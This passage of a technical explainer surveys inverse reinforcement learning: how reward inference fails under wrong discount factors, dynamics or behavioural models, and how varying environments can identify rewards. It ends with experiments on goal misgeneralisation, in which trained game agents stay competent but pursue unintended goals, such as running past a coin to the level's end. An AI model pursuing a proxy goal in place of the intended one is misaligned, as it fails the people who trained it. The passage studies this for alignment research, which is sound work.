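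This protection disappears when the agent's most common choice is a mistake. A mouse that usually stops for a nearby crumb, even though it would do better to go on to the cheese, will seem to prefer the crumb. Systematic biases often produce mistakes of this kind, so even the safest of the three models fails for the errors that distinguish people from noisy optimisers.

Confusing even two standard models can mislead an observer about the reward. Suppose one room has ten buttons that all earn 0, and another has one button that earns 1 and nine that give severe shocks. The second room is better for an agent that presses the right button. But a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 gets a randomness bonus of log 10, about 2.3, in the first room and almost none in the second, so (ignoring discounting) it usually chooses the first. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational will infer that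 the first room has the better reward.

### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

The observer also has to know how much the agent discounts the future and how its environment works. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about either, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. The result holds for almost any sensible behavioural model, because it requires only that potential shaping or redistribution over successor states leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. They wrote in 2023 that small errors would presumably still lead to similar policies.

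Their later results, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), are less reassuring. They measure the distance between two rewards in three steps. First, they remove the effects of shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only in these ways. They then scale each replacement to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the two. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose in the worst case by pursuing one reward instead of the other.

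They prove that if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, unless the agent's actions make no difference in the environment. To see why, suppose the maze has a side passage that the mouse must leave one step after entering. Compare the mouse's true reward with one that adds 900 for entering the passage and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. If the mouse's discount factor is 0.9, the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The mouse behaves the same under both rewards, so the observer infers the same reward in both cases. But suppose the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.89. Under that discount factor, the second reward makes the passage worth 10 more than the first does, which can change the best route, so the inferred reward can't be right in both cases.

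The same result holds for any error in the dynamics. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a grid has a slippery floor, so an agent that steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1, 3 and 1, which also average 1. If the rewards for other directions follow the same pattern, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. But if the floor isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. The distance between the two rewards without the slipperiness is 1, so no inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both.

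A third result is that small errors in the observed policy, from a slightly wrong behavioural model or limited data, can reverse the inferred reward's ranking of policies. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment is soft-optimal, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and its reward depends only on the state. If B is better than A by 0.002, the agent goes to B with probability 0.50025. If B is worse by 0.002, the probability is 0.49975. These two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but even after four million observed choices the standard error is 0.00025. A very slight habit of pressing one button more than the other could therefore reverse the conclusion. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because shaping can make a reward as large as we like while the agent stays almost indifferent about where it goes.

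These theorems describe only the worst case, and one pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee even if the method works well for most others. The two-state example concerns an agent that is almost indifferent, and the side-passage example needs larger amounts as the error in the discount factor shrinks. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor is harmless because discounting no longer affects which policies are optimal. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, but there is no general level of accuracy beyond which the observer can rule out large errors.

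### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the planner instead of assuming it. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with good and bad squares and could slip sideways on any move. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, or took long detours to avoid them. Others overestimated or underestimated the chance of slipping, or looked only a few steps ahead.

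The learned planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its structure is modelled on a standard planning algorithm, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. In the first method, the experimenters trained the network on tasks with known rewards until it reproduced the agent's behaviour. They then froze the network and, for each new task, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched what the agent did. The second method used no known rewards and learned the planner and the rewards together, while keeping the planner close to optimal.

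Learning the agent's biases could improve the inferred reward compared with assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this harmed the results much more than learning the biases helped, even when the experimenters supplied some of the true rewards. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. The main weakness was the network's accuracy, so better networks than those used in these 2019 experiments could change the balance, but researchers would still need to know some of the rewards or assume that the agent is near-optimal.

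A known bias can even make it easier to infer a person's reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person near a hole could try for either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one it is. An optimist risks the hole to try for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell.

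### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They compare their result to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, with the agent's reward in place of "ought" and its behaviour in place of "is". People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since people can't work these out from behaviour alone either, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

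Some assumptions let the observer use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he is ahead. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

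If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. This would distinguish the two explanations if the program's variables represent what their names suggest. If Alice is a person, the observer would first have to work out what the relevant processes in her brain represent. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand would help in practice, but only because we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

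Manipulation creates a similar ambiguity. If a misleading advertisement persuades someone to buy a product, we can say that the person now wants it, or that the advertisement led them to act against a preference that hasn't changed. Both descriptions predict the purchase, but a machine that uses the first will count manipulation as helping the customer.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

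Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the behavioural model with a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. For demonstrator k, the observer declares a number εₖ and keeps only rewards for which

(best possible return) − (demonstrator k's return) ≤ εₖ

The observer then keeps the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. Suppose there are three routes, X, Y and Z. One demonstrator takes X and loses at most 1 compared with the best route, and another takes Y and loses at most 3. The returns for X, Y and Z could be 5, 4 and 6, so the best route may be one that neither demonstrator took. They could not be 2, 4 and 6, because the first demonstrator would then lose 4.

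Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of possible rewards or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require the declared limits to be true. The first is that the best policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. The second applies even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, but it requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that any reward under which the best policy is clearly bad would also put at least one of them over their limit.

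Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, while in the other, each knew only one portal and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far, on average, the behaviour that is best under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so lower numbers are better.

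| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill, new method | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, new method | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test shows the advantage more clearly. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give higher rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, so it learns little from a group in which almost everyone ignores any given shortcut. In another test, the researchers trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic tasks that required calling five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy and 50% for a model that gave every answer the same score.

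The method still requires someone to specify how competent the demonstrators are. Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that no demonstrator can lose more than 1. A limit of 1 on this loss therefore leaves every reward possible. If the limit is too small, it can exclude the true reward. To choose among the remaining rewards, they also assume that some baseline behaviour is substantially worse than the demonstrators'. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but this requires an independent standard of good performance.

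## Which changes of environment tell candidate rewards apart?

If several rewards lead to the same policy in one environment, more runs there can't separate them, but a change of environment can. In each new environment, the observer rules out the rewards that call for behaviour different from the agent's, leaving those consistent with its behaviour in every environment so far.

Amin and Singh write K(E, π) for the set of state rewards under which the policy π is optimal in the environment E. After n environments, the remaining candidates are the intersection

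K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ)

Suppose that only two squares, x and y, carry a reward, that the agent can stay on a square and collect its reward on every step, and that γ is 0.8. In one maze, both squares are five steps away and the agent goes to x, so R(x) is at least R(y). In a second maze, x is eleven steps away and y is four, and the agent goes to y. The seven extra steps to x multiply its value by 0.8⁷, about 0.21, so R(y) is at least 0.21R(x). In a third maze, x is six steps away and y is four, and the agent goes to x, so R(y) is at most 0.8²R(x), or 0.64R(x). Together the mazes place R(y) between 21% and 64% of R(x), which no single maze does. The first maze is now redundant because the third gives a tighter upper limit.

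New walls don't separate the cheese reward from the corner reward if the cheese stays in the upper right corner. An environment is certain to separate two rewards only if no policy is optimal there for both.

Strict elimination also requires an agent that never makes mistakes, because a single mistake could lead the observer to discard the true reward permanently. If the agent is noisy, the observer can instead use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward after each environment.

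### What no experiment can remove

Amin and Singh prove that two state rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they become identical after rescaling to

(R − min R)/(max R − min R)

which puts the worst state at 0 and the best at 1. The differences that disappear in this rescaling are the representational unidentifiability that no experiment can remove. (The units would still matter to someone who had to weigh one person's reward against another's.) All other differences are experimental unidentifiability, which the right environment can remove.

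To see why, suppose two rewards have the same best and worst states, but state s is worth 0.4 on this scale under the first and 0.6 under the second. The experimenter can let the agent choose between staying in s and taking an even chance of the best or the worst state. The gamble is worth 0.5, so an agent with the first reward takes it and an agent with the second stays in s.

Constant rewards are an exception, since they fit any behaviour. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes misjudge agents that do have goals, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to find the reward only if the agent isn't indifferent.

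### If the experimenter can build any environment

Amin and Singh turn the choice between a state and a gamble into an algorithm for an agent with d states.

The first stage finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state in the pair is at least as good as the other. Each environment tests up to d/2 pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best state, and the same number again to find the worst.

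The second stage estimates the reward of every other state on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In state s, one action keeps the agent in s. The other is a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α, so the gamble is worth 1 − α. The reward of s is at most 1 − α if the agent takes the gamble and at least 1 − α if it stays. The experimenter starts with α at 0.5 and adjusts it after each choice so that the next one halves the range of possible rewards. Each state can have its own α, so one environment narrows the range for every state, and about log₂(1/ε) environments give an accuracy of ε.

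The total therefore grows as log d + log(1/ε), or log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the experimenter needs ten environments for the best state, ten for the worst and six for the rest, or 26 in all.

The number is so small because the observer sees the agent's choice in every state of every environment and the experimenter can connect the states in any way. In a real maze, no arrangement of walls lets a mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh themselves call this degree of control unrealistic. The agent would also have to know the odds of each new gamble, or its choice would reflect its ignorance as well as its reward.

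### Choosing from a fixed menu of mazes

Most experimenters can choose only from a limited set of environments, such as the mazes they can build by adding and removing walls. Observing the agent in all of them would reveal the most, but observation often takes a lot of time or effort. Amin and Singh measure the remaining uncertainty by the volume of the set of surviving rewards. Their *greedy* algorithm always picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the most volume, whichever surviving reward is the true one.

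The greedy choice works well because environments have diminishing returns: an environment removes at least as much volume if the experimenter tries it early as if they try it late. In the example with x and y, the first maze would have removed nothing if it had come after the third. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that if the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a volume F with n environments, the greedy algorithm removes at least F − ε with n ln(F/ε) environments. For example, if the starting volume is 1, about 46 greedily chosen environments remove at most 0.01 less than the best strategy is guaranteed to remove with ten.

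They tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 grid, where the experimenter could place walls between squares. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the others had none. The discount factor was 0.8. The experimenter had to find the six rewarding squares and discover that five were each worth a tenth of the sixth. The table shows the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations in which the experimenter saw the agent's whole policy.

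| How the experimenter chose the mazes | Number of mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One maze, best result over many mazes and settings | 1 | more than 5 |
| At random, better of two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedily | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedily | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze figure is a best case, because Amin and Singh chose the best maze and setting after seeing the results. Even so, the error was more than half the largest reward. Random mazes helped a lot at first but then seemed to stop helping, probably because a typical random maze could add little new information by then. The greedy algorithm's results kept improving, although it only approximated the ideal choice by comparing ten sampled mazes in each round.

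The agents were exactly optimal, and most squares had no reward. Such sparse rewards suited the method because its final step favours rewards with few nonzero values. The experiment shows the benefit of choosing mazes well when the model of the agents' behaviour is correct.

### Two environments for a soft-optimal agent

With a soft-optimal agent, each environment yields equations instead of inequalities, and two environments can be enough.

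Suppose the observer knows the policies π₁ and π₂ of a soft-optimal agent with the same reward in two environments. The environments can have different transition rules or different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. The formula for rewards that fit a policy now applies twice, with an unknown value function v in the first environment and u in the second. Both versions must give the same reward, so for every state and action

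λ log π₁(a|s) + v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s')]

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown values.

The equations determine the reward unless the observer can change v and u without upsetting the balance. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

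w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s')] = z(s) − γ₂E₂[z(s')] for every state and action

holds only when at least one of the functions w and z is constant. Their Theorem 2 states that, for such a pair of environments, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is determined up to a constant. Each side of the condition is a shaping term, so the condition requires the two environments to have no hidden change in common except adding a constant.

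Changing only the discount factor is often enough to tell candidate rewards apart, because a patient agent cares more than an impatient one about where an action leads. An experimenter can imitate a lower discount factor by ending the game at random. In a numerical test with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted a reward to a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was not the true one. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors, from each of six random starting points.

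### Solving the two-state example

The same method distinguishes the flat reward from the B-favouring reward in the example with states A and B, where both led to the same policy. Suppose the B-favouring reward is the true one, and the experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions in A. As before, γ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Before the swap, the agent chose "stay" with probability 0.20 in A and 0.80 in B. Afterwards, it chooses "stay" with probability 0.67 in A, where that action now leads to B, and 0.815 in B. The observer knows these probabilities but not the reward.

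Each row of the table gives two expressions for the same reward, one from each environment. The first number in each expression is the logarithm of the action's probability.

| State and action | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.609 + 0.5v(A) | −0.400 + u(A) − 0.5u(B) |
| A, switch | −0.223 + v(A) − 0.5v(B) | −1.109 + 0.5u(A) |
| B, stay | −0.223 + 0.5v(B) | −0.205 + 0.5u(B) |
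| B, switch | −1.609 + v(B) − 0.5v(A) | −1.687 + u(B) − 0.5u(A) |

To check the condition, we remove the logarithms and replace v with w and u with z. The third row gives w(B) = z(B), and the fourth then gives w(A) = z(A). The first row becomes 0.5w(A) = w(A) − 0.5w(B), so w(A) = w(B). Both functions are constant, so the environments are value-distinguishing.

Now write D for v(B) − v(A) and D' for u(B) − u(A). Subtracting the second row from the first, and the fourth from the third, gives

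−1.386 + 0.5D = 0.709 − 0.5D'
1.386 − 0.5D = 1.482 − 0.5D'

The first equation gives D + D' ≈ 4.19 and the second gives D' − D ≈ 0.19, so D is 2, the difference in value under the B-favouring reward. If the observer sets v(A) to 0 and v(B) to 2, the middle column of the table gives that reward for every state and action. An agent with the flat reward would have chosen the same actions as before the exchange, and the same equations would have given D = 0.

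The observer can now also test the model. The two policies contain four independent probabilities, but the reward has only three numbers apart from the constant. If the four original equations have no common solution, no soft-optimal agent with a fixed reward could have produced both policies.

### When a correct design gives a fragile answer

A pair of environments can satisfy the condition and still be almost useless. Suppose the exchange in A happens at random on a fraction q of moves, and the agent knows q. Let ΔA and ΔB be the changes in the log-odds of choosing "stay" in A and in B. The equations then give

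v(B) − v(A) = (ΔA + ΔB)/q − 2ΔB

If the exchange happens every time, q is 1 and the answer is ΔA − ΔB. An error of 0.01 in ΔA then changes the answer from 2 to 2.01. If the exchange happens on one move in a hundred, the same error changes the answer from 2 to 3. Errors of this size are hard to avoid, since even after 60,000 visits to A, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.01.

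The second environment is so similar to the first that the agent hardly changes its behaviour, and the observer must divide a tiny difference by a tiny number. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring this fragility with the *singular values* of the system of equations, which show how much the equations' values change when the unknowns change in different directions. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant never matters, so the useful measure is the ratio of the largest to the second smallest. In the two-state example, this ratio is 3 for the full exchange and about 330 for the rare one. The best second environment is therefore one in which the candidate rewards would lead to very different behaviour.

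### Several experts, and things that nobody controls

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the condition in a form that is easier to check. They arrange the coefficients of the unknown values in a matrix and show that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix's *rank*, the number of independent equations, is one less than the number of unknowns. For two experts who share a reward, the required rank is 2n − 1, and for m experts it is mn − 1. The rank depends only on the environments and discount factors, so an experimenter can check a design before observing any experts.

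If the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, tiny errors can make a redundant equation look independent and inflate the computed rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value to exceed a margin that grows with the estimation error. The rank was the required 35 in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. In a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward either by changing how often the agent slipped or by changing only the discount factor.

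Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something that develops on its own, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. A farmer who likes sunshine and a farmer who likes rain make the same decisions if those preferences have nothing to do with their crops, since neither can change the weather.

The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that the rewards that fit two experts all give the right policy in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind from four directions pushed the agent. Observing up to four experts under different wind patterns narrowed down the reward, but observing more did not narrow it further. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it led to the optimal policy under a wind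 pattern the observer had not seen.

A model of a firm's investments gave a similar result. The firm chose how much to invest while its productivity changed at random. The model had 400 states, so two experts would have needed a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. The observer could still predict how the firm would invest when its productivity varied much more. Additional experts could not have determined the reward, but when Rolland and colleagues also assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the behaviour of the same two experts determined the weights exactly.

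### Deadlines

A deadline provides some of the same variety without any change to the environment. In A, the agent with the B-favouring reward switches with probability 0.60 on the last step and 0.80 on the step before, so the log-odds of switching are 1 higher on the earlier step. This increase equals the discount factor, 0.5, times the difference in value between B and A on the last step, so that difference in value is 2. With the flat reward, the log-odds would be the same on both steps.

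Cao and colleagues' theorem about deadlines extends a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and co-authors for deterministic environments with no reward at the deadline. One of its conditions is that the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. The mouse that has to move at every step on a chessboard fails this condition, because it can't reach black and white squares in the same number of steps. Any deadline of at least 19 steps is enough if the transitions are deterministic, the mouse can stand still on its starting square, and every other square is within 18 moves.

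The observer has to learn the agent's policy separately for each number of remaining steps, which takes many runs. The reward also must not change as the deadline approaches, but for people under time pressure it may.

### Adding a known reward

The experimenter can also keep the environment fixed and change the agent's task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person has the same unknown reward θ in every task, and that each task adds a known reward R. For example, a driver's concern for other road users would be part of θ, and a reward for parking successfully would be part of R. A machine that knew only R might park well but box in the neighbouring cars.

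Known rewards R also let the learner find the scale of the unknown reward θ, much as an employer can learn how strongly someone dislikes a job by raising the wage until they accept it. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can use the same simple environment each time. In each state, the person can stay or move permanently to a reference state with a total reward of zero. If they stay in s, θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. The learner adjusts R(s) in every state at once, so that each demonstration halves the range of possible values of θ(s). If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate it to within 0.01, however many states there are.

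Usually the learner can't choose its tasks, so in a second version of the problem they arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and the learner proposes a policy for each. The person demonstrates a better policy only if the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts as if the reward at its centre were correct. After each mistake, it can cut the ellipsoid in half through the centre and fit a smaller one around the half that remains. Amin and colleagues prove that this learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown reward values. In the worst case, every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

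The learner can meet this guarantee without finding the reward. If it is given the same task every time, it can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, even though its estimate of the reward is still wrong. It is certain to have found the reward to within ε only if no possible task could cause another mistake.

A third version, between these two, has a fixed environment and freely chosen task rewards. The learner can identify the reward if the available policies differ enough in how much time the person spends in each state. If the person's actions have no effect on the state, no task reward will reveal anything.

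Amin and colleagues also consider a person who demonstrates single runs instead of whole policies. They ask for a run that begins in the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state. Their bound on the number of mistakes then grows roughly as d²/ε².

### Choosing the environment where ignorance costs most

The greedy algorithm treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important, including uncertainty that would never affect what anyone does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment where acting on current beliefs would cost the most. For each environment on the menu, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss

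E[(best return under R) − (policy's return under R)]

where the average is over the rewards R that the learner still considers possible. They then ask the expert for a demonstration in the environment where even this smallest loss is largest.

Suppose the learner assigns 70% probability to the cheese reward and 30% to the corner reward. In a training maze, going to the upper right corner is best under both, so the expected loss is zero. In a second maze, the cheese is in the lower left and there is time to reach the cheese or the corner but not both. The best policy there is to go to the cheese, with an expected loss of 0.3 (ignoring discounting), so the rule selects this maze. The rule also avoids mazes that nobody could solve, because a policy can't lose much where even the best return is low.

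Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with an expert who walks to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. In any one maze, repeated demonstrations would show only the nearest goal. After one run in each of three chosen mazes, the method located all three goals and most of the lava. The learner treats the expert as noisily optimal, so a mistake by the expert makes the true reward less probable but doesn't rule it out. In wider tests that included simulated robots, Kleine Buening and colleagues report that choosing the environments reduced the number of demonstrations needed and made the learned rewards more reliable under new dynamics.

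If the largest expected loss falls to zero, optimizing the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in every available environment. The learner may still be wrong about rewards that matter only in other environments.

### A reward that stays fixed

All these designs assume that the agent's reward stays the same while the environment changes. But a mouse that has eaten in one maze may care less about cheese in the next, and two drivers in different cities may want different things. Experimenters can sometimes make the assumption hold by adding variables such as hunger to the state, but they have to know which variables to include.

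The observer can't always tell from the results that the reward has changed. If an exactly optimal agent seeks cheese in one maze and avoids it in the next, only constant rewards may fit both behaviours, which should at least make the observer suspicious. In the two-state example, the observer can use the extra equation to detect some changes in the reward, but others would satisfy it and lead to a wrong answer. The designs also assume that the observer knows how the agent plans, and an observer who is wrong about that can misread behaviour in every environment.

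| Design | What varies | What the observer must know | What the design identifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of dynamics | Where each action leads | An optimal agent's whole policy in each environment | State reward up to scale and a constant | Whether anyone has that much control |
| Greedy choice from a menu | For example, the walls of a maze | The same | Nearly as much as the best strategy with somewhat fewer environments | Differences that no environment on the menu reveals |
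| Two or more environments, or discount factors | Dynamics or patience | A soft-optimal agent's policies, λ, the dynamics and the discount factors | Reward up to a constant, if the rank is high enough | Preferences about things the agent can't influence; large errors if the environments are too similar |
| Deadline | Number of steps left | A soft-optimal agent's policy at each step, and the final reward | Reward up to a constant, if the possible paths are varied enough | Cases like the chessboard |
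| Tasks that the learner chooses | A known reward added to the unknown one | An optimal person's behaviour in each task | State reward up to a constant, including its scale | Whether the person's own reward is the same in every task |
| Tasks that others choose | Environment and known reward | Which proposals the person rejects, and a better policy for each | A limit on the number of mistakes | Possibly the reward itself |
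| Environments with the largest expected loss | Dynamics, from a menu | A prior over rewards and the form of the expert's noise | A reward that works across the menu, if the expected loss reaches zero | Rewards that matter only outside the menu |

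## What happened when trained agents were tested on goals that training had not separated?

The designs above assume that an observer can model how the agent plans. Experiments on trained neural networks are usually simpler. Researchers train an agent in an environment where two goals lead to the same behaviour, change the environment so that the goals conflict, and watch what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues did this in four games, including the maze with the cheese in the corner. They describe the results as the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

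### Four games with two possible goals

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. The networks saw only the pixels on the screen. They usually trained on 100,000 levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

| Game | What earned reward | What went together in training | Change for the test | What the agent did |
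|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The coin and the right-hand end of the level | Coin at a random spot | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The cheese and the upper right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Yellow and the line shape | A yellow gem and a red line instead | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
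| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Collecting keys and opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It still did this well after the coin was moved, so it had kept its skills. The 89% figure for the gem comes from 102 runs and leaves out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach it.

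As with the mouse and the cheese, moving the coin reduces ambiguity about both the policy and the reward. An observer can see what the agent does in levels where the coin is elsewhere, and if the only goals under consideration were "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", the observer can now rule out "reach the coin".

The result for keys and chests is harder to interpret. An agent that wanted only chests would waste time by collecting spare keys, so Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect keys, with occasional visits to chests. But the agent might instead have wanted chests and planned badly, because in training a key was always worth picking up. The pictures of keys in the corner of the screen only show how many keys the agent is carrying, yet it sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach them, which favours the first reading.

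When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent ran past the coin much less often in the test, and randomizing more levels reduced these misses further. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

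The agent's behaviour was harder to change in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere by then.

### The end of the level or the wall?

The goal "reach the right-hand end" is still ambiguous. CoinRun's levels end in a wall, and in training the coin lay next to it, so an agent that moves right and an agent that seeks the wall behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by letting the agent walk through the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

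The network's *actor* chooses the actions. Its *critic*, whose output gives a different answer, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, an action becomes more probable if it leads to a better result than the critic predicted. After training, the critic has no effect on what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to value the wall, so in the levels with the passable wall its estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent then walked away from that spot because the actor had learned to move right.

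It is therefore misleading to speak of a single goal for this network. The programmers rewarded reaching the coin, the critic's estimates suggest a goal of reaching the wall, and the behaviour suggests a goal of moving right. In the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, a single reward determines both the value function and the policy, so an observer who learned either one would be learning about the same goal. In a trained network, the critic and the actor can reflect different goals wherever the difference did not matter during training. Predictions of what the finished agent will do should be based on the actor, but the critic matters if training resumes, because its estimates then affect how the actor changes.

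The passable wall rules out the goal "stay at the wall", but it leaves open every goal that calls for moving right on both sides of the wall, such as getting as far right as possible or seeing new scenery. It also leaves open whether the agent has a goal at all or only a habit of pressing the button for moving right.

### Yellow, or bright in one colour channel?

Choosing the yellow gem over the red line looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out what caused this choice.

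They noticed that the game in the original test shrinks its picture to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the network. In a large maze, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler version with small mazes, clearly visible shapes and pure colours. Most of the 100 agents they trained to reach a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so poor visibility doesn't fully explain the result.

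The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one, and many of the agents chose the line. An agent that wanted yellow things would have gone to the gem again. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colours. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both the red and green channels. A network can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and the training reward doesn't favour one over the other. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel and a green line is invisible in the red channel.

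The table shows what different agents would choose on a black background.

| What the agent looks for | Red line or yellow gem? | Green line or yellow gem? |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow objects | Gem | Gem |
| Lines, through the green channel | Gem | Line |
| Lines, through the red channel | Line | Gem |
| Lines of any colour | Line | Line |

If the agent takes a yellow gem over a red line, that rules out the last two rows but doesn't distinguish between the first two. An observer who stopped there could easily conclude that the agent prefers yellow when it actually looks for lines.

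The colour channels explain only part of the agents' preferences. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if the channels mattered, but this accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel. Given a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents went for each, and the researchers could not say why.

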